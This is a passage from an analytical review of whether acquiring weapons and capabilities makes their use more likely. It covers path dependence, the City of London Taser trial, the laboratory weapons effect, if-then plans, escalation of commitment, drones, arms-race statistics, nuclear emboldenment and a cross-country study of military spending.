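The theory also supports the claim that investment locks in a line of development. A government that buys one kind of missile trains engineers to maintain it and builds bases to suit it, so its next purchase is likely to be a newer version of that missile. This can continue for decades without the weapons being used. Governments with nuclear weapons have kept replacing and improving them, but nobody has used one in war since 1945.

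Path-dependence research gives much less support to the claim that possession leads to first use. Once a capability is built, using it takes less money and effort, but this is a one-time reduction that nothing then reinforces. If that reduction makes first use likely, the cost model explains why without path dependence.

Investment in one capability can still make its use more likely indirectly, by weakening the alternatives. Suppose a government could achieve a net gain of 30 through a military operation or 35 through diplomacy, so it sends its diplomats. Over the next decade, it funds the army instead of the diplomatic service, which loses its best staff and can then achieve a gain of only 25. When the same situation arises again, the government uses force for the first time, although the operation would still yield a net gain of only 30. A historian testing this explanation would need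 to show that the investment caused the alternatives to decline.

The use that gets reinforced may also be legitimate. A police force that flies its drone over mountains every weekend may get better at finding hikers. This practice makes misuse easier only if the misuse requires the same skills, as following a journalist would. Practice may also discourage misuse, because officers who have always had a supervisor's approval before a flight may expect to need it.

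### Critics and tests

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that path dependence rarely matters. In Pierson's summary, they distinguish mistakes that people could have avoided from those they could not. If everyone chose as well as possible with the information they had, it makes little sense to call the outcome inefficient. Avoidable mistakes would matter, but they argue that markets make these rare, because an investor who can see that a neglected technology will be better in the long run can pay for its development and keep the profits. Critics have also disputed the favourite examples of path dependence, including the claim that the QWERTY keyboard beat better designs.

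Pierson replies that social scientists want to know why events took the course they did, whether or not anybody could have chosen better. He adds that nobody can patent a good political institution or raise venture capital for it, so the market's way of correcting bad paths is largely missing in politics. But he accepts that knowing about path dependence may be little help to policymakers who cannot recognise a bad path in advance. A government deciding whether to build a dangerous capability has the same problem.

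Most of this argument is about whether the path is efficient, not whether it is harmful. In Liebowitz and Margolis's account, investors correct mistakes that lose them money. They have no such reason to correct a practice that harms outsiders, such as selling spyware to abusive governments, which may be very profitable.

Other critics doubt that researchers can tell when path dependence has occurred. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that people now apply the term to almost any process in which they can find increasing returns. But a process can have increasing returns without its early steps affecting the outcome. If wiretaps get cheaper with practice but were the cheapest method to begin with, every police force may end up relying on them, whatever it tried first.

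Vergne and Durand (2010) argue in *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence* that it remains unclear why path dependence occurs in some cases but not others, how it differs from increasing returns, and what would count as evidence of it. They recommend replacing historical case studies with more controlled methods, such as simulations.

Sydow and colleagues had already proposed that a researcher should show three things: that the organisation persists with a pattern despite a better alternative, what mechanism reinforced the pattern, and what event set the mechanism going. This is stricter than pointing to an old decision and a present habit. But a researcher who starts from organisations that are already locked in will miss those where a similar event did not lead to lock-in, which is the selection problem Geddes described. Historical case analysis was still the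 most common method in the work that cited Sydow and colleagues' article over the following decade.

One simulation bears on whether leaders can stop a practice that has started to reinforce itself. Petermann, Schreyögg and Fürstenau (2019) built an agent-based model, in which simulated individuals follow set rules and respond to one another, and set a formal hierarchy against a self-reinforcing process. Sydow and colleagues report that the hierarchy prevailed at first, but its influence faded and the organisation eventually became locked in. A steep hierarchy or a strong leader could hold the process back only for a time.

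This is a warning for anyone who relies on orders from the top to limit how staff use a database. It applies less to a weapon that needs a president's approval each time, because staff cannot spread its use among themselves. The result also depends on the rules the researchers gave the simulated staff. For a capability that nobody has yet used, how self-reinforcement begins matters most, but Sydow and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody has simulated it. Arthur's models, like the urn, start with self-reinforcement already in place.

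### How organisations leave a path

Sydow and colleagues count a path as broken once the organisation has a real choice again, which requires at least one better alternative that it could adopt. Forbidding the old practice therefore does not break the path if there is nothing to replace it.

Acting early takes much less effort. After a single red draw, adding one black ball by hand makes the two colours equally likely again, but after 98 reds in a row it would take 98. If the early uses of a capability have a similar influence, close scrutiny of the first few operations should achieve more than the same effort spent on the hundredth.

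The remedy also depends on what keeps the organisation on its path. If it is learning, which is hard to undo, a new method may need a subsidy until people are as good at it as at the old one. The police force that kept storming buildings might have to pay for years of training before its negotiators did as well as its assault teams.

People can coordinate a switch more easily if each is confident that the others will switch too. Pierson gives the example of Britain's move to metric units, which the government could arrange by setting a common rule. He calls it a modest case, because switching costs were fairly low and the main difficulty was getting people to change together. Governments could perhaps abandon a shared type of weapon in the same way, but each would need to trust the others to give it up.

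Organizations sometimes leave a path without planning to. Sydow and colleagues cite Intel, which quit the memory-chip business partly as a by-product of other decisions, although its top managers were emotionally attached to it. Outside shocks and new leaders can also make change possible, but people inside the organization still have to act, and under threat they may stick to what they know.

Weapons manufacturers have also switched to civil production. Jing and Benner (2016), as described by Sydow and colleagues, compared Chinese military manufacturers making this switch in two regions. It was much easier in the region with a greater variety of institutions, which gave firms more openings for other work. Switching can end investment in weapons without removing the capability, because engineers who move to civil work still know how to make weapons.

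## Experiments on weapons, plans and commitment

Assigning weapons at random rules out anticipation as an explanation, but researchers have rarely done this with real weapons outside a laboratory. One team did so with Tasers in the City of London, the capital's financial district.

### The City of London Taser trial

A Taser fires barbed probes that give a disabling electric shock. The City of London Police was the first force in England and Wales to test issuing Tasers more widely to frontline officers. In the 2016–17 trial, criminologists randomly chose which shifts would include officers carrying Tasers. Researchers studying military equipment given to US police, by contrast, have to allow for differences between the forces that received it and those that did not.

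Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019) reported in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* that officers carrying Tasers used force 48% more often than officers on shifts without them. Officers on the Taser shifts who didn't carry one used force 19% more often. Across the whole police force, the rate was 23% higher on Taser shifts.

Officers rarely used the Tasers, drawing one nine times and firing it twice in 5,981 incidents, according to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results. Nearly all the extra force must therefore have been of other kinds, and much of it was probably mild. *Majority of use of force incidents do not involve weapons, data suggests* (Thompson, 2020) describes an analysis of 45,661 records from 16 police forces in England and Wales. Officers used handcuffs in about three-quarters of the incidents, and only handcuffs in about half.

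Handcuffing a suspect is often lawful, so more force does not necessarily mean more misuse. Ariel and colleagues counted five complaints on Taser shifts and nine on the others. They also counted six assaults on officers on Taser shifts and three on the others, a doubling they regard as significant. Both differences are weak evidence. If assaults were equally likely on both kinds of shift, nine of them would split at least as unevenly as six to three about half the time. Under the same assumption, 14 complaints would split at least as unevenly as nine to five about 42% of the time.

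Barak Ariel, who led the study, thinks that suspects became more aggressive when they saw a Taser and that officers responded with more force. He notes that complaints and injuries to suspects did not rise, which suggests to him that the police were not starting the trouble. But officers carrying a Taser might also feel confident enough to step in sooner. Thompson notes that police records don't show whether an officer was assaulted before or after using force, so they are little help in choosing between these explanations.

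The researchers recommend hiding the Tasers from view, which would also test the explanation. Hiding them should remove most of the effect if suspects are reacting to the sight of the weapon, but not if carrying one makes officers more confident, because the officers will still know it is there.

### Were the carriers sent to riskier incidents?

The Police Federation of England and Wales, which represents rank-and-file officers, objected in *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* that officers with Tasers attend more dangerous incidents because they have Tasers. It also called the number of assaults tiny and the City of London an unusual force, with fewer than 700 officers.

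Officers who carry Tasers may use force more often because they are sent to more of the dangerous incidents. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 incidents are dangerous, and officers use force in half of those and in none of the others. Controllers send Taser carriers to 400 incidents, including 80 of the dangerous ones. The carriers use force 40 times, in 10% of their incidents. Their colleagues use it 10 times in the other 600, which is less than 2%. Carriers appear far more likely to use force, but the total is 50, the same as it would be if nobody had a Taser.

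Sending carriers to the dangerous incidents could therefore explain some of the 48% increase. It could not by itself explain the 23% increase across the force, because moving incidents between officers on the same shift doesn't change the total. It should also have reduced the use of force by their colleagues, which instead rose by 19%, unless those colleagues attended the same dangerous incidents.

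The force-wide figure has a different weakness. Tasers were assigned to shifts at random, but the shifts with Tasers also had a different mix of officers. Ariel (2019) reports in lecture slides, *What Police Wear and Why It Matters*, that 58 officers qualified to carry Tasers and made up about 40% of those on duty during Taser shifts. They worked only occasionally on the other shifts. Officers in England and Wales volunteer to carry a Taser, and the volunteers may already have been readier to use force.

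If the 58 officers handled 40% of incidents and their colleagues behaved as usual, the 58 would have had to use force about 58% more often than their colleagues to produce the whole 23% increase. That would be a large difference in temperament, and it would leave the 19% increase among their colleagues unexplained. But a smaller difference could explain part of the result. The researchers could have removed this doubt by having the same officers work some shifts with Tasers and others without.

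A national survey gives some support to the Federation's premise. *Policing with (and without) Tasers* (2026) found that Taser-authorised officers were concentrated in frontline roles and reported more assaults. The link with assaults remained after the analysis allowed for frontline work. The survey cannot show whether Tasers provoke assaults or whether authorised officers get the hardest jobs even within the front line.

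Published accounts also differ on the size and length of the trial. The University of Cambridge describes 400 shifts with Tasers and 400 without, over a year. Ariel's slides list 678 shifts over six months.

### Other studies of Tasers

No other force seems to have published a repeat of the London trial. The most similar large study is from Chicago, where police began issuing Tasers to patrol officers in March 2010, having largely restricted them to sergeants before. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in outcomes for a group affected by a policy with the change for a less affected group.

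In Chicago, Taser use rose sharply at first, with little reduction in other kinds of force. After the police retrained their officers, Tasers replaced more of both the milder and the more severe kinds. Injuries to officers fell, injuries to civilians did not change, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that officers fired their guns less.

The fall in officers' injuries in Chicago seems to conflict with the doubling of assaults in London. But Chicago's officers already carried guns, so a Taser made them look little more armed than before. In London, the Taser was often the only visible weapon of its kind.

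In *Impact of TASERs on Police Use-of-Force Decisions*, Sousa, Ready and Ault (2010) randomly gave Tasers to some officers before training scenarios in which actors played resisting suspects. Officers with Tasers were less likely to use pepper spray or a baton against an aggressive suspect, and less likely to shoot when the threat was potentially lethal. The suspect was already resisting when each scenario began, so the experiment could show what officers chose once force was likely, but not whether having a Taser made force more likely.

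The Dutch police also ran pilots before introducing Tasers. NSCR (2022), the Netherlands' institute for research on crime and law enforcement, concluded that the pilots show nothing about whether Tasers calm situations or prevent worse violence, because the evaluation looked only at incidents in which officers used a Taser. This is the selection problem Geddes described, but here the police could have designed the study differently.

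### The weapons effect in the laboratory

Ariel's explanation draws on an experiment that Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage published in 1967 as *Weapons as Aggression-Eliciting Stimuli*. They told 100 male students that a partner would judge their work by giving them electric shocks, with more shocks for worse work. In fact, the experimenters had decided in advance whether each student got one shock or seven. The student then judged the partner's work in the same way. For some students a rifle and a revolver lay on the table, while for others the table was empty or held badminton rackets.

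Students who had received seven shocks gave back an average of 6.1 when they thought the guns belonged to their partner and 5.7 when they thought the guns had nothing to do with him. The average was 4.7 when the table was empty and 4.6 when it held the rackets. Among students who had received only one shock, the guns did not increase the number of shocks they gave. The guns seemed to make men more aggressive only when they were already angry.

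Other psychologists had trouble repeating the result. In *The Elusive Weapons Effect* (1971), Monte Page and Rick Scheidt suspected that students who saw a revolver beside the shock machine guessed what the experimenter hoped to see and played along.

The largest review is *Effects of Weapons on Aggressive Thoughts, Angry Feelings, Hostile Appraisals, and Aggressive Behavior* (2018), by Arlin Benjamin, Sven Kepes and Brad Bushman. They combined 151 estimates from 78 independent studies with 7,668 participants. On average, the presence of weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations of other people and aggressive behaviour, but did not significantly increase anger. Some of these averages did not hold up when the reviewers adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, and they concluded that the published studies exaggerate parts of the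 effect.

In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Ariel says that researchers have replicated the 1967 experiment 78 times. The review includes the same number of studies, but many of them measured thoughts or judgements rather than aggressive acts, so the evidence for a change in behaviour is weaker than 78 replications would provide.

Familiarity with weapons also matters. Bruce Bartholow and colleagues found in 2005 that pictures of hunting guns brought aggressive thoughts to mind more in people who did not hunt, while pictures of assault guns did so more in hunters. Soldiers who handle a weapon every day may therefore react to it less than students do. The effect also depends on seeing the weapon or a picture of it, so it could easily matter when two patrols meet at a border, but ministers deciding whether to launch a missile would not be looking at it.

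### If-then plans

Armies prepare plans as well as weapons, and psychologists have studied how making a plan affects what individuals do. One of them, Peter Gollwitzer, distinguishes a goal, such as "I want to exercise more", from an if-then plan, such as "if it is Monday at seven, then I will go for a run". In an experiment he published with Veronika Brandstätter in 1997, students agreed to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and to send it within two days. About three-quarters of those who had specified when and where they would write it did so in time, compared with about a third of the others.

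Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006). The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. *The When and How of Planning* (2024), a review by Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer, covers 642 tests. Effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the outcome, and were larger when people were strongly motivated and had rehearsed the plan.

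Sheeran, Thomas Webb and Gollwitzer found in 2005 that if-then plans helped students study only if they already strongly intended to. The plans did not give students the goal of studying, so the research does not support the claim that writing an invasion plan makes a peaceful government want to invade.

There is reason to think that planning can cause more attacks. Suppose 20 of 100 governments want to attack a neighbour, and without a detailed plan half of them miss their chance. If planning raises the proportion that attack from 50% to 70%, there are 14 attacks instead of 10, although no government has become more hostile. The 20 governments made plans because they anticipated attacking, but the plans still caused four of the attacks.

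If-then plans can also support restraint. Saaid Mendoza, Gollwitzer and David Amodio (2010) gave people a computer task in which they had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or harmless objects. Participants who had first planned to ignore a man's race, or planned how to respond to each kind of object, made fewer mistakes. A rule such as "if the target is within a mile of a hospital, call the legal adviser" might work the same way, provided the officer wants to follow it.

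Most participants in these studies made plans for themselves. In a government, one person writes the plan, another approves it and a third carries it out, perhaps years later and without ever having shared the goal.

### Confidence once war seems certain

Deciding to act may also change how people judge their chances. Heinz Heckhausen and Gollwitzer argued that people weigh options fairly openly before a decision, which they called the Rubicon, but afterwards focus on carrying it out and become less receptive to doubts. In an experiment by Gollwitzer and Ronald Kinney (1989), participants pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a light that came on regardless of what they did. Those who had just been planning how to carry out a decision of their own overestimated their control more than those who were still weighing one up.

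Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney applied this idea to governments in *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011). They argue that leaders who come to believe war is imminent switch to this second way of thinking and become overconfident, and may then choose riskier military plans or ignore a late chance to negotiate. One of their examples is the outbreak of the First World War, when confidence rose as the fighting approached.

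In Slantchev's model, such overconfidence can be enough to start a war. Suppose the territory is worth 0.6 and fighting costs 0.35. A leader who thinks she has a 50% chance of winning expects to gain 0.30, less than the cost of fighting, so she holds back. If the approach of war raises her estimate to 60%, with no change in either army, she expects to gain 0.36 and attacks.

This suggests how preparation could cause a war that nobody planned. A government mobilises as a precaution, its neighbour concludes that war is coming, and the neighbour's leaders grow too confident to settle. But the laboratory studies do not show that drawing up a contingency plan is enough to produce this confidence. Participants were planning projects they had already decided on, whereas staff officers write plans for many wars they expect never to fight. Historical statements of confidence are also hard to interpret,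 because a leader who has decided on war has good reason to sound sure of victory whatever she privately believes.

### Escalation of commitment

Barry Staw tested escalation of commitment in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) with 240 business students. Each played an executive of a company with $10 million to spend on research in one of two divisions. Half chose the division themselves, and the others read that a predecessor had chosen it. Staw then told them that the division had done well or badly and gave them another $20 million to split between the two divisions.

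Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13.1 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division between about $8.4 million and $9.4 million on average. Staw concluded that people who feel responsible for a failing choice invest more to justify it.

Later results varied. Max Bazerman, Toni Giuliano and Alan Appelman (1984) found a similar pattern in groups as well as individuals, but Scott Armstrong, Nicole Coviello and Barbara Safranek (1993) did not find it when they adapted the task to marketing decisions. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Birga Thurow-Kröning and Dieter Frey (2009) attributed the extra spending to people's preferences. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, whereas many people who inherit someone else's choice would have picked the other. Once the researchers accounted for these preferences, responsibility no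 longer explained the extra spending. This is the problem of anticipation on a small scale, since the students' existing beliefs led to both the choice and the later investment.

Past spending can also directly affect people's decisions. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer (1985) asked people to imagine running an aircraft company and deciding whether to spend $1 million on a plane invisible to radar, after a rival had brought out a better one. When the project was 90% complete and the $1 million would finish it, 41 of 48 people said they would spend it. When the company had not yet spent anything on the plane, only 10 of 60 said they would.

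Both experiments measured further investment, so they help explain why a government finishes a weapon it no longer needs, but not why it would fire one. Someone might want to use an expensive weapon to justify buying it, but neither experiment tested this. Escalation of commitment bears more directly on the use of force after an operation has started badly, when the leader who ordered it must choose between sending more troops and admitting a mistake.

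Replacing the person responsible may help. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) found that Californian banks tended to acknowledge bad loans after senior managers had left. A new government might likewise find it easier to scrap a failed programme than the government that started it, even though it inherits the staff and routines. If-then plans may also help. Marlone Henderson, Gollwitzer and Gabriele Oettingen (2007) found that people were more willing to abandon a failing strategy if they had planned how to respond to disappointing results.

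### Drones and the cost of using force

Drones let a government attack without risking a pilot. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018), James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested whether this makes force more acceptable. They described possible military operations to Americans and randomly varied how the United States would carry them out. People supported drone strikes more readily than sending ground troops, but their support differed much less between drones and piloted aircraft. Acquiring drones may therefore add little public support for attacks in a country that already has an air force.

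For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg ran crisis games with national security professionals in which an opponent shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Teams that lost a drone responded with more restraint.

Drones could thus lead to more missions but fewer crises per mission. Suppose a government flies either 10 missions a year with pilots or 30 with drones, and loses one aircraft in every ten missions. If it retaliates for every pilot lost but for only one in four drones, it would retaliate once a year on average with pilots and 0.75 times with drones. If it flew 50 drone missions, it would retaliate 1.25 times. The experiments suggest the direction of each effect, but not how many missions a real government would add.

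The people who would use a new weapon do not always want it. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) surveyed American service members who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they preferred piloted aircraft to drones when friendly troops were in danger, even though this put pilots at risk.

### From individuals to institutions

Many of these experiments used students or members of the public, who may not think like ministers or generals. Joshua Kertzer (2022) reviewed 48 experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that elites usually responded to the experimental changes in much the same way. This makes survey results more useful, but even experts answering a questionnaire do not face the consequences of a real decision, such as people dying.

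Institutions also decide in groups, and a group might correct its members' mistakes. Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) with biases that tend to make people favour force, such as taking greater risks to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. But the groups were temporary and made up of strangers, while a real cabinet can get legal advice, wait a week or ask an ally, and its members may have opposed one another for years.

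The London trial involved a real institution, but each officer decided within seconds and without asking permission. It is a better guide to capabilities that many staff can use on their own, such as a police database, than to weapons that need a president's order. It also provides little evidence about deterrence. People in the City could not know which shifts had Tasers, so they could not learn to behave differently on those shifts. If issuing Tasers widely and permanently would make people less inclined to fight the police, the trial would miss that effect.

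Experiments that give some officers Tasers for a shift also miss the slower changes that organisational theories predict, such as a specialist unit looking for new work or negotiators losing their skills. Testing for those changes would require an experiment on whole organisations. A government that intended to equip 40 police forces could choose 20 at random to equip first, then compare the two groups for several years before equipping the rest. A similar experiment with missiles is unlikely, because a government would have to give them to neighbouring states chosen at random.

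## Statistical studies of armed states

Researchers who study whether armed states fight more cannot assign weapons at random, so they have to work with what governments chose to build. They can compare the same government over time, or compare pairs of states that armed with pairs that did not. Either way, they have to account for the possibility that governments armed because they expected a conflict.

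### American forces and American interventions

Fordham found that greater military capabilities lead the United States to use force more often. Because a state may build capabilities when it already expects to use force, he also examined why the United States builds them.

Officials may enlarge the navy because a past war stretched it, or because they expect to need it. Fordham found that past uses of force influence what the United States builds, but found only weak evidence that decision-makers can anticipate their current needs.

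Weapons take a long time to build, so they could plausibly affect decisions that nobody had in mind when ordering them. Suppose officials order ten destroyers for a crisis they expect in Asia, and the ships arrive seven years later. By then Asia is quiet, but there has been a coup in the Caribbean, and the president might intervene because the ships are available.

A government can intend to use force without foreseeing any particular crisis. A president who wants the United States to police the world may buy a bigger fleet and also intervene wherever trouble breaks out. Her intention would lead to both the ships and the interventions even if she were bad at predicting crises. Past conflicts can also make it hard to tell what caused an intervention. If a long quarrel with one country leads to an intervention, then to a larger army, and then to a second intervention, the army may look like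 the cause of the second intervention when the quarrel caused both the buildup and the intervention.

Fordham also found that the link between military spending and the use of force had weakened as the United States moved towards fewer, more valuable weapons and better-paid personnel. One possible reason is that such forces are harder to spare. If the same budget buys either ten ordinary ships or two excellent ones, sending one ship to a minor crisis takes a tenth of the larger fleet but half of the smaller one.

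The result comes only from the United States, which is an unusual case. The country has had little reason to fear invasion, so its leaders have mostly used force by choice.

### Arms races

Studies of arms races look at pairs of states that build up their forces against each other. The usual unit of analysis is the militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Researchers count how many of these disputes became wars.

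Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) found that disputes almost always ended in war if they followed an arms race and almost never did otherwise. Paul Diehl (1983), in a reply with the same main title, used different coding and found no clear relationship. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Sample tried to settle the argument by testing the rival measures on the rival sets of disputes, including Diehl's measure on all disputes between major powers.

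| | Disputes after an arms race that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, with Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Wallace's figures depended heavily on two coding decisions. The first was how to identify an arms race. Wallace did not publish his scores, critics could not reproduce them, and his method could count cases in which only one side was arming. Suppose, for example, that an index multiplies the two states' annual growth rates in military spending. If one state's spending grows by 30% and the other's by 4%, the pair scores 120. If both grow by 10%, the pair scores only 100, even though only this second pair is racing.

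Wallace's other decision was to split the world wars into pairs of opponents, so that three states fighting two others counted as six wars. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war around them was already years old. If 20 of Wallace's 23 wars after arms races were pairs from the two world wars, counting each world war once would leave five wars in ten arms races, or 50%. That is much lower than 82% but still far above 4%, so in this example splitting the wars would not account for the whole relationship.

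Diehl's table is weak evidence too, because it contains only 12 wars. If arms races made no difference, three or more of those wars would still fall among the 13 arms races by chance about a quarter of the time. His figures are therefore compatible with arms races having no effect, but also with arms races doubling the risk of war. They don't support the maxim that a state should prepare for war if it wants peace, since the rate of war was not lower after arms races.

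Sample found a positive and significant relationship whichever measure and set of disputes she used, and removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference. If every dispute were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the table less than once in 1,000 times. But the same rivals often have several disputes, so the disputes are not independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

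She also found that many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had counted as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war within five years. An arms race could well lead to war a few years later. But some countries that had a dispute without an arms race will also have gone to war within five years, and a fair comparison has to count those wars too.

Sample (2002) pointed out in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* that nearly all the early studies covered only major powers, and she extended the test to minor states. Major powers have more wars to study, but they also have more enemies and wider interests, so findings about them may not apply to other countries.

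### Disputes that never started

All these tables include only disputes that occurred, so they leave out those that an arms race prevented. Fearon described this selection effect in crises, and it can reverse a result. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals have an arms race and another 100 do not. The pairs without an arms race have 40 disputes, of which four (10%) become wars. Arms races deter most challenges, so the pairs with one have only ten disputes, of which two (20%) become wars. Arms races halve the number of wars in this example, but a researcher who looks only at disputes will conclude that they double the danger.

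Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with this by identifying arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, states whose leaders regard each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. Arms races were associated with more disputes and more wars. If the hundred pairs in the example were typical, arms races would have been associated with fewer of both.

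Hostility between two states could cause both an arms race and a war, so Gibler and colleagues also modeled the start of a dispute separately from its escalation to war. They again found no sign of deterrence.

Their result is the best evidence in this debate that arms races do not keep the peace, but it does not show that arms races cause wars. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes the difference between enemies and friends, but some rivals are much more hostile than others, and the same pair may be far more hostile in one decade than the next. Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl argued in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011) that earlier tests had neglected rivalry, which could lead to both arms races and wars.

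An arms race also involves two states building up weapons. If one arms for defence and the other then attacks it, the case counts as an arms race that led to war, even though the first state did not misuse its weapons.

### Nuclear weapons and smaller conflicts

Nuclear weapons might embolden a state even if it never fires them. Its leaders may think that other states will put up with threats or small attacks, because resisting could lead to nuclear war.

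In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) compared pairs of states between 1945 and 2000. When one of the two had nuclear weapons, the pair had more low-level conflict but not more wars. When both had them, the pair was not significantly more or less likely to fight at any level. Earlier work had suggested that two nuclear states were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Statistical models can produce absurd ratios like this when a group is small and has had hardly any wars.

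Bell and Miller found that the extra conflict was better explained by states widening their interests after getting the bomb, and so having more to quarrel about, than by nuclear weapons acting as a shield. A shield should make its owners more willing to confront states with stronger conventional armies. If the bomb led states to widen their interests, the capability would still have changed its owner's behaviour. But a state that is becoming a great power might build the bomb and widen its interests for the same reason, without either causing the other.

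Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed the evidence and found that the result depended on Bell and Miller's decisions to include every pair of states and to use pooled models, which treat all observations as comparable after adjusting for the control variables.

Including every pair of countries matters because most pairs cannot fight. A world of 190 countries has 17,955 pairs, and most are like Bolivia and Nepal, which have no reason to go to war and no way to reach each other. Nearly all of these pairs are non-nuclear, so they add thousands of peaceful years to the non-nuclear side of the comparison. Several nuclear states, by contrast, can send forces almost anywhere.

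Pooling data from different states can make nuclear weapons appear to increase aggression even when they have no effect. In a hypothetical example, a large state starts two disputes a year for ten years, builds the bomb, and continues at the same rate for another ten. Over the same 20 years, each of 20 small non-nuclear states starts one dispute a decade. The average is 2 disputes per state per year with the bomb and about 0.15 without it, so a pooled comparison without controls makes nuclear states look about 14 times as aggressive. Controls for size and power will narrow this gap but may not close it.

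When Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, allowed for such differences, the emboldening effect was no longer robust, but there was a robust deterrent effect. Other states were less likely to target nuclear-armed ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Nuclear Weapons and Low-Level Military Conflict*, also found some deterrence when they compared states before and after they got nuclear weapons. Getting an arsenal reduced the risk that non-nuclear states would start a dispute with them, but did not seem to deter other nuclear states. Suh, by contrast, reports fewer disputes whether or not the opponent is nuclear-armed.

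Comparing each state with its own past better accounts for lasting differences between states, but it leaves few cases. Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and data that begin in 1945 don't cover the United States before it had them. States also tend to seek the bomb when they feel threatened. If the threat then fades for other reasons, the bomb will appear to have caused the calm.

Suh argues that nuclear weapons might deter without emboldening because other states may believe a nuclear threat from a country defending its own territory but doubt one from a country trying to seize another country's. He accepts that nuclear weapons may embolden states in some cases. He also points out that aggressive behaviour can have other causes. North Korea, for example, was already timing military provocations around US elections before it had nuclear weapons.

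The word "embolden" covers several changes in how a state behaves. *Beyond Emboldenment* (Bell, 2014) divides them into aggression (pursuing existing aims more belligerently), expansion (taking on new aims), independence (acting without allies' approval), bolstering (supporting allies more strongly) and steadfastness (refusing to back down when challenged). A count of disputes mixes these together. A state that stops giving in to a bullying neighbour may have more disputes than before, but few people would call that misuse.

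Another long-standing argument, the stability-instability paradox, is that two nuclear states will feel safer fighting small conflicts because neither dares to start a large one. Bailo and Goldsmith, in *Ignore the Paradox*, call the evidence for it "very flimsy" and cite Bell and Miller's finding that nuclear pairs had no more low-level conflict than other pairs. But Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies got mixed results because they overlooked indirect conflict. When they included it, pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to fight indirectly. However, the United States and the Soviet Union, the best-known nuclear pair, would have had reasons to back opposing sides even without nuclear weapons, because they were competing for influence all over the world.

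### Military spending in 161 countries

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed, combines spending figures with a list of armed conflicts for 161 countries over 75 years. Benmelech and Monteiro count a country as in conflict in any year when it takes part in fighting between organised sides, at least one of them a government, that kills at least 25 people in battle. By this measure, countries were in conflict in 26% of the years observed.

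Their basic equation is

Conflictᵢ,ₜ = μᵢ + λₜ + γ log(Spendingᵢ,ₜ) + β Conflictᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + error,

where i is the country and t is the year. The term μᵢ absorbs anything about a country that stays the same, such as a hostile neighbour, and λₜ absorbs anything that affects all countries in a given year, such as the end of the Cold War. The β term allows for the fact that a country at war last year is likely to be at war this year. What remains is γ, the link between spending and conflict. Its size depends heavily on what else is in the equation:

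| Controls | Change in the chance of conflict with 12% more spending |
|---|---|
| None | +0.5 percentage points |
| Country only | +1.3 |
| Year only | +0.4 |
| Country and year | +0.2 |
| Country, year and conflict in the previous year | +0.05 |

The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The final one is reasonably precise, with a margin of error from a fall of about 0.1 points to a rise of about 0.2. Benmelech and Monteiro treat it as an upper bound, because states that expect a war spend more beforehand, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is.

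The result depends on the period, though. The estimate is positive in data that stop at any point up to 1997, but it shrinks gradually from the 1970s onwards and is indistinguishable from zero once the later years are included. Most of the arms-race studies use data from before that change.

Benmelech and Monteiro also used conflict up to 20 years later as the outcome. Over these longer periods, 12% more spending is associated with a fall of about 0.6 percentage points in the chance of conflict. Raising spending by 12% every year for ten years, which would roughly triple it, is associated with a fall in that chance from 26% to about 24%.

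The effect is small enough for modest errors to matter. If governments arm because they expect conflict, the estimates would hide some deterrence, as the researchers say, but other errors could make arming look more peaceful than it is. Governments spend most on arms in dangerous periods, which eventually end. A country that armed against a threat in 1980 may have been at peace in 1995 because the threat had passed, and controlling for fighting in 1979 would not account for a threat that had not yet led to any. Growing economies could also bias the estimates, since they pay for larger armies and may have fewer rebellions, but adding national income to the equation left the estimates almost unchanged.

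More spending also makes wars deadlier. When the governments in a conflict spend 12% more, annual battle deaths rise by about 1.8%. Combined with the 2.4% fall in the chance of conflict, this leaves expected deaths only about 0.6% lower. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different datasets, but it suggests that higher spending reduces deaths by even less than it reduces the chance of conflict.

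### Democracies, autocracies and internal wars

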